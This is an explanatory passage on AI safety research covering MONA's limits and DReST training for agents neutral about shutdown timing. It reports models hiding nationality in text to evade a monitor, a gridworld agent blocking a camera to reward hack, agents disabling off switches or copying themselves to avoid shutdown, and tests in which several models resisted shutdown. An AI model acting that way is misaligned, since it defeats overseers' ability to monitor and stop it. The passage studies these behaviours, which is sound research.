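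The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information between steps, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused this. Farquhar and colleagues present the result as a model learning to evade a monitor, but in one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid nationality. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention it.

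The third environment is a grid in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, because the designers want only one box in the hole. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both, which earns more reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box. As the researchers lengthened its horizon, it became more likely to block the camera. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with large errors it did well without hacking at some horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published difference between the two kinds of training.

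### Where approval goes wrong

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot could flatter its user, and a myopic recommender system could still show clickbait. Farquhar and colleagues reply that people usually find single bad steps easier to spot, and that designers should keep steps small enough to evaluate. They recommend combining MONA with other oversight methods.

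Overseers who use results to correct their own errors can weaken MONA's protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as approval for the rewritten text. The model again hid nationality in the text, this time for the frozen copy to use. A prediction market could have the same problem, since traders might notice the hidden clue and raise their forecast without telling the overseer why. If the overseer rewards the final result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

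The overseer therefore has to base its approval on what it can foresee, which limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder. The move turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer would probably have rejected it.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback but argue that an agent could still do better than its overseer, because recognising a good plan is easier than devising one. They also argue that people who can't follow a plan can't tell whether it is brilliant or exploits a mistake in the reward. AlphaGo's reward contained no such mistake because winning at Go is easy to define, but few jobs are as easy to define. In January 2025 they recommended MONA only for later systems whose plans people can't reliably check, and preferred better monitoring for the systems of the time.

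### No preference about when to stop

A designer could also give an agent a deadline, after which it prefers to be shut down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) doubt that any deadline is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. They propose an agent that can plan far ahead but doesn't care how long it runs. It should have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown.

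Under a behavioural definition of preference, an agent prefers one trajectory to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) violates the completeness axiom, so no single utility function can represent its choices. It can still discount reward in the usual way when it compares trajectories of the same length, so it may prefer to finish a task sooner.

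Their training method, DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, has an agent repeat the same short task many times. In repetition i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier repetitions in which the agent chose a run of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most coins it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent can choose a short or a long run. After two short runs, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. Alternating would be best, but the agent can't tell the repetitions apart, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as many coins as it can in either case.

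Thornley and colleagues measure these two things separately. If P(l) is the probability of a run of length l, then

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ most coins possible at length l),

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

In their main gridworld, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 3 in a long run. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward.

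| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.936 | 0.199 | Nearly always presses the button and takes the 3 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 | Presses about half the time, then takes the best coin it can reach |

The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the other agents. A designer may not know m for a complicated job, so Thornley and colleagues also tested DReST without dividing by m. When one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which means the agent chose its less common length at least 11% of the time.

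### From random choices to accepting shutdown

An agent that doesn't care how long a run lasts might decide at random whether to allow shutdown, which would be undesirable. Thornley and colleagues reply that real agents rarely choose the length of a run outright. They choose between actions that make different lengths more or less likely, and an agent willing to pick a length at random has no reason to give anything up to change those probabilities. Thornley (2025) proves that POST and some further conditions lead an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

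Suppose an agent can spend some time disabling its off switch, which costs it one coin however long the run lasts.

| Action | Coins if the run is short | Coins if it is long | Chance of a long run | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6.0 |
| Disable the switch | 1 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 |

An agent that maximises expected coins disables the switch, but one that compares the actions separately at each length leaves it alone, because doing so gets it one more coin whatever the length.

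This result depends on resistance to shutdown making the agent worse at collecting coins. If copying itself to a second computer prevented shutdown and also made the agent work faster, it would collect more coins at every length, and neutrality about length would not stop it from making the copy. Thornley and colleagues assume that for every way of resisting there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at some length. They describe their argument that advanced agents will meet the necessary conditions as plausible but somewhat speculative.

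Thorstad objects that such an agent reasons like a tax dodger who thinks, "If I'm going to jail, I'd rather not have paid, and if I'm not, I'd also rather not have paid." The dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In the main gridworld, a DReST agent collects about 2.5 coins per run where an ordinary agent collects about 3. If the coin in the longer run were worth 300, the averages would be about 151 and 300. The usefulness metric doesn't capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

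The loss matters because developers want agents that work for a long time. Thornley and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they aim to build agents that pursue complex goals autonomously. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses tests by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and then announced that the next request would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test of three models, a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply.

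Thorstad concludes that these tests are weak evidence about dangerous situations, since they involve a single harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. They also don't show that concern for distant reward caused the resistance, because the models may just have been finishing the list. Limiting an agent's concern to the current episode would not stop it from resisting interruption to finish that episode.

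### Goals that outlast the training horizon

BoMAI has a short horizon by definition, because its program calculates which action maximises reward in the current episode. MONA and DReST rely on training to limit how far ahead an agent cares, and a short training horizon doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. An overseer who keeps approving steps towards next year's results might teach an agent to care about next year. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model with a "character" from other training might still carry out a multi-step hack.

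Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a backup for agents whose other goals have gone wrong. They acknowledge that neutrality could also fail to carry over to new situations, but hope it is easier to teach than human values because it is simpler. Simplicity helps, but it isn't enough, since "get the coin" is a simple goal and the CoinRun agents still learned to run to the end of the level.

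*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and language models. An October 2026 update to an online summary of the same name reports that DReST agents were 11% more useful than ordinary agents in test environments when trained with PPO, and 17% more useful with A2C, another common algorithm. These figures use the measure that ignores what an agent loses by not extending its run. The update also reports that four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters were useful and neutral in contexts they had not seen in training. The researchers reran the language-model experiments because the order of the options had partly driven their earlier results. In the new experiments, they randomised the order and let the models reason before answering.
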